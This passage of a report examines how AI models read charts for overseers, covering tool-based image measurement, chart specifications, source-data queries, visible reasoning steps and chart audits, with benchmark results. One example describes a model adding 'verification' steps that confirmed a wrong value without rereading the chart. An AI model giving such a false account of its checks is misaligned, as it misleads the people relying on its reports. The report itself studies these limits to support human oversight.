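| Inventing an answer when the chart has none | No | Directly | No | No | – |
| Using the wrong filter or tab | No | No | No | No | DashboardQA |
| Overlooking something abnormal | No | Partly | Partly | Directly | ARFBench |
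| Placing a value on the wrong side of a limit | No | No | No | Partly | – |
| Giving a range that is too narrow | No | No | No | No | – |

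## Measuring the image with tools or reading the underlying data

Most of the tests so far gave a model one look at a fixed image, but an overseer can often also give it tools or the underlying data. Suppose a service's response time peaks at 252 milliseconds on a log axis. A model that can run code can crop the chart, find the pixel rows of the peak and of the ticks at 100 and 1,000, and calculate the value. If interactive software drew the chart, the model may be able to read the chart's specification, a file that tells the software what to draw and usually contains the plotted numbers. Or it can skip the chart and query the source data, here the database of recorded response times.

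Models are bad at judging a mark's position on a chart and converting that position to a value. Measuring the image with tools replaces both steps with arithmetic, though the model still has to pick the right mark. If the model can read the chart's specification, it doesn't need to measure. The source data may also include information the chart leaves out, but the model then has to choose the rows, the time window and the calculation, which the designer had already done for the chart.

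### Measuring with code

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 tasks with images that biologists use at work, such as gels, photographs of cells and plots of cell measurements. Each model first answered from a single look at the image, then worked as an agent that could crop, enlarge and measure it with code.

| Model | Single look | With code | Tokens used, relative to a single look |
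|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.5% | 45.8% | 37 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.5% | 35.2% | 285 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Six of the seven models gained between 14 and 43 points, so they must already have had much of the biological knowledge they needed. The agents also had far more tokens to reason with, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of looking closer from that of thinking longer. The software around the model also affected scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, but 40.4% in OpenCode, another coding tool.

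Even the best agent failed on about a third of the tasks. The researchers attribute these failures mainly to misunderstanding what an image represents, which measuring can't correct. Many of the images aren't charts, so the gain on a monitoring dashboard could be quite different.

The November version of the test by Artificial Analysis counts only tasks solved on all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Astra each solved around three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% on every attempt. An overseer who tried Kimi once on each task would not have seen this difference.

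Models that did more inspection did not reliably give better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61% but cost about thirty times as much as Sol, which cost 6 cents per task.

In one task, the models had to estimate a protein's weight range from its position on a gel, using a scale at the side that works like a log axis. The protein appears as a faint spot, with an arrow pointing to it from the printed number 22. The correct answer is 40–50 kilodaltons.

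- GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image fourfold, looked at it and answered correctly after six turns, without measuring anything.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the scale and calculated 53.0 kilodaltons for the position of the printed number, 49.7 for the tip of the arrow and 48.7 for the spot. It also answered correctly.
- Grok 4.7 took 27 turns, drew grids and guide lines, viewed 20 images and answered 50–70.

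Grok seems to have used the label's position instead of the spot's. The two are only 13 pixels apart, but they are on opposite sides of the 50-kilodalton boundary. More precise measurement would not correct this binding error, because Grok would still be measuring the wrong mark.

These comparisons are between different models, and a model that struggles with a task may inspect the image for longer. They therefore don't contradict Lau and colleagues' finding that the same model usually does better with tools. But a long record of crops and measurements is weak evidence that an answer is right.

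### Querying the chart's specification

Plotly, a popular charting library, stores each chart as a structured text file, or specification, with the data, axis ranges and colours. *Beyond Pixels* (Lu, Shin and colleagues, April 2026) gave agents two kinds of tools for such charts. One returns the specification, and the other lets the agent zoom, hide a line, or select a region and list the points in it. To check whether two lines cross, an agent can zoom in where they come close and then look up the coordinates in that range.

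The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 500 charts with 6,706 yes/no questions, half of which had the answer "yes".

| Tools available | All questions | Line charts | Vertical bar charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 77.8% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Manipulating the chart | 78.5% | 70.3% | 82.6% |
| Reading the specification | 80.2% | 70.9% | 85.3% |
| Both | 80.6% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

An accuracy of 81% is low for an agent that can look up exact values, but the agent never had the original specification. It received a static picture, redrew it as a Plotly chart and then queried its own copy. If it misread a bar while redrawing, the copy's specification contained the same mistake. On charts that the agent had redrawn well, the tools raised its average score from 83% to 86%. An agent connected to the original chart would skip the redrawing and probably do better.

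Tools can also lower a weak model's score. The smallest Qwen3-VL model in the test fell from 94.8% to 87.0% with tools. The two strongest Qwen models gained less than one point, but they already scored above 95% without tools.

In a separate study, 12 researchers explored a dataset with both versions of the agent, without knowing which was which, and 11 preferred the one with tools. Their preference doesn't show that its answers were more accurate.

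A specification also helps an overseer because it records the range and direction of each axis. An agent can find a truncated or inverted axis there without having to notice it in the picture. But the file usually contains only the data that the chart shows, so a wrong filter or a selective time window affects the file too.

Some chart files contain precise positions even without a data table. PDF and SVG files can store a chart as drawing instructions, with coordinates for every point and line. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, convert these coordinates back into data. As in reading a chart by eye, two labelled ticks are enough to work out the scale a (the distance per unit) and the position b of zero. The value v of a mark at coordinate u on a linear axis is then

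v = (u − b)/a

On a log axis, the same steps give the logarithm of the value.

The coordinates can be extremely precise, so the main source of error is working out a and b from the printed tick labels. This limits the result to three or four significant figures, or an error of about 0.01% to 0.1% of the axis range. On an axis that shows availability from 99% to 100%, the error is at most about 0.001 percentage points, easily small enough to tell 99.95% from a limit of 99.9%.

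The precision of the coordinates depends on the program that made the file, and some programs round them heavily. A screenshot doesn't store the coordinates, so if a dashboard can export a panel as an SVG or PDF, the export may be much more useful to an agent than a screenshot.

### The same questions from figures and tables

Zhang and colleagues used the same questions to compare measuring an image with reading the source data. They rewrote 500 questions from PlotGround to remove any mention of a figure. For example, a question about the point labelled CHAC1 in panel A became a question about how strongly a drug changed the activity of the gene CHAC1. They left out questions that the paper's text already answered.

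Claude Sonnet 5 then answered each question three times as an agent in Claude Code. It always had the paper's text, along with the figures, the data tables or both.

| Material | Within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.408 | 139 seconds |
| Tables | 97.4% | $0.113 | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.115 | 51 seconds |

With tables instead of figures, the agent made 13 errors rather than 50 and cost 72% less. Adding figures to the tables improved the score by only four questions, which could be due to chance.

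With figures alone, the agent took about 26 turns per question. It repeatedly cropped and enlarged the panel, and in most runs it measured pixel positions in the image data. Its measurements were accurate when it found the right mark. Among the answers that passed the 5% test, the median error was 0.39%, or about one pixel on a bar 240 pixels tall. The agent scored 90.0%, well above the 74.4% that Claude Sonnet 5 scored from a single look, but the two tests also differed in question wording, image resolution and available text.

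With tables, the median error among accepted answers was 0.001%. The error is this low partly because the researchers calculated the correct answers from the same tables, so an agent that picks the right cells and the right calculation will match the answer almost exactly. The questions also favour tables because PlotGround leaves out values that are hard to trace to a table, and real monitoring databases are often less tidy.

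When the agent had both tables and figures, it opened a table for 492 of the 500 questions and looked at a figure for only 20. In 13 of those 20 cases it also used a table, usually before looking at the figure. An overseer who provides a chart along with its data therefore can't assume that the agent will compare them.

### Making each step visible

Whichever method a model uses, a person can check its answer more easily if the steps are visible. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) describes Chart-RVR, a training method published in September. It trains a model to write down the chart type, a table of the values it has read and its calculation steps before it answers. Training rewards the correct chart type, correct table cells and steps that resemble a reference solution, as well as the correct answer.

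If a model reports only that errors rose by 50%, a person has to repeat the whole task to check it. When the model also lists 40 errors last week and 60 this week, the person can compare each value with the chart and then check the arithmetic.

In one of the researchers' examples, the correct value on a line was 21%, which the Chart-RVR version of the model read correctly. Two other versions, one prompted to explain its reasoning and one trained to imitate written explanations, picked the right line but read 14%. The version trained on explanations also added "verification" steps that confirmed the wrong value without reading the chart again.

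Asking an untrained small model for the same three parts made it less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters gave these results:

| Method | ChartQA | EvoChart |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 82.0% | 48.7% |
| Prompted to show the three parts | 73.1% | 29.6% |
| Trained with Chart-RVR | 84.6% | 53.4% |

EvoChart consists of irregular charts from real sources, none of which the researchers used for training.

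The visible steps still contained many errors. The researchers checked whether each number a model cited while gathering evidence was within 5% of any value in the true table. On EvoChart, 18% of the Chart-RVR model's numbers had no match, compared with 31% for the prompted model. This check misses some errors, because a number read from the wrong line would still match a value in the table. The Chart-RVR model's extracted tables were no better on EvoChart than the prompted model's. Their error score, which runs from 0 to 2, was 1.22 after training and 0.99 before it, though a cell had to match exactly to count as correct.

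GPT-4o rated the Chart-RVR explanations 4.4 out of 5 for ease of verification, compared with 2.4 for ordinary step-by-step explanations. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and they leave to future work whether exposing the steps makes errors easier to repair.

A model's written account of its work can differ from what it did, so it helps to record its actions too. The IBM agents that Siddharth and colleagues describe log every call to a model or tool. An engineer can use these logs to trace a wrong answer to the step that caused it, such as a query for the wrong hour. But each agent keeps its own log, so the engineer has to combine several to follow one request.

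### Limits of source data

The most obvious limit is that the data may not be available. Only 28% of the preprints that Zhang and colleagues started from included a spreadsheet or similar table. An old pressure gauge stores no data, and a supplier may share a dashboard but refuse access to the database.

An agent with access to the underlying data can still query it incorrectly. Maddi and colleagues built AgentFuel, a tool that generates time series with planned events, so the correct answers are known in advance. They used it to create data for an online shop, a set of industrial sensors, and a mobile phone network in which one failing link disrupts the cell sites connected to it. Six agents answered 24 questions per dataset, three times each.

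| Kind of question | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count or average | How many product views were there? | 73% |
| Depends on the order of events | How many product views occurred while users had an item in their cart? | 34% |
| About an incident | What was the average delay on the affected link during the incident? | 10% |

Even on simple questions, agents sometimes chose the wrong time interval or table. On questions about the order of events, they often lost track of earlier events, for example by counting product views without checking whether the cart was empty at the time. On questions about incidents, they usually assumed a time window and applied fixed thresholds, when they should have compared each link with its own past behaviour.

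Asking the agents again was a poor way to check their answers, because they gave the same response across repeated runs 76% of the time on average, and a second attempt rarely turned a failure into a success.

The test is small, and the models are no longer current. The newest were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one product apparently still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents ran in their standard setup, without the extra information about the data that some of these products can store. Accuracy on the network questions rose by 17% when the researchers used automatic prompt optimisation. Newer agents would probably do better, particularly on the simple questions.

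The contrast with the 97.4% in PlotGround is still informative because PlotGround's questions name the experiment, condition and statistic, so the agent mainly has to find the right cells. With a question about "the incident", the agent also has to decide which measurements belong to it. An overseer can remove much of this uncertainty by specifying the service, time window and calculation, and asking the agent to show its query.

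The size of the data is another limit, but mainly when someone pastes the numbers into a prompt. In ARFBench, where many series were too long to paste, GPT-5 did better from plots than from text. An agent that can run queries can instead have the database calculate the maximum of a million values and return one number. The agent still has to decide what to query, and a plot can help it find which hour to examine more closely.

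### When the chart itself is under audit

Sometimes the overseer wants to know whether a chart is correct, for example when a contractor's report says that a service met its target. Reading the source data alone isn't enough for this, so the agent has to read the chart and the data separately and compare the results. The remedies for misleading charts, extracting a table from the chart or redrawing the chart from that table, can't be the only check either, because they reproduce any false values in the original.

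The chart with a bar at about 7.7 instead of 8.28 is one of the eight PlotGround figures that disagreed with their own data. Its scale is a negative logarithm, so the bar shows a probability almost four times as high as the one in the table. The axis limit of 8 doesn't explain the difference, because a bar too long for the chart would have reached the edge.

Another figure showed survival curves for animals of three genetic types. The type whose curve reached zero first was not the one that died out first in the data. The labels may have been swapped, but the researchers couldn't determine the cause in any of the eight cases. They also couldn't tell whether the figure or the table was wrong.

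Eight cases among 1,205 candidate questions is about 0.7%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often published figures are wrong. The earlier check discarded questions when the agent's reading was off by 15% or more, and it may also have removed the most serious discrepancies.

Such errors are rare enough that most alarms from an automatic check would be false. Suppose 7 of 1,000 charts differ from their data by more than 5%, and an agent reads 90% of charts to within 5%, as in the figure-only test. It would wrongly flag about 99 of the 993 correct charts. A person would have to examine about 106 charts to find the seven, rather than all 1,000. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend the method only for selecting cases for human review.

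A chart stored as drawing instructions allows a more precise comparison. Sun and Xiao decoded the figure behind the Chinchilla scaling law, an influential estimate of how a language model's loss depends on its size and the amount of training data. From the recovered points, they reproduced other researchers' published correction to the law's confidence interval. They check each extraction by redrawing the recovered data and comparing the marks, lines and ticks with the original. This check doesn't cover the text, so a chart with false axis labels could pass it.

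An auditor should have the agent record its reading of the chart before it sees the data, because the agent in PlotGround rarely looked at the figure when it also had the data. Comparing the chart with the data finds only errors that arose between the two. If a sensor froze at a normal value, the table and the chart will agree.
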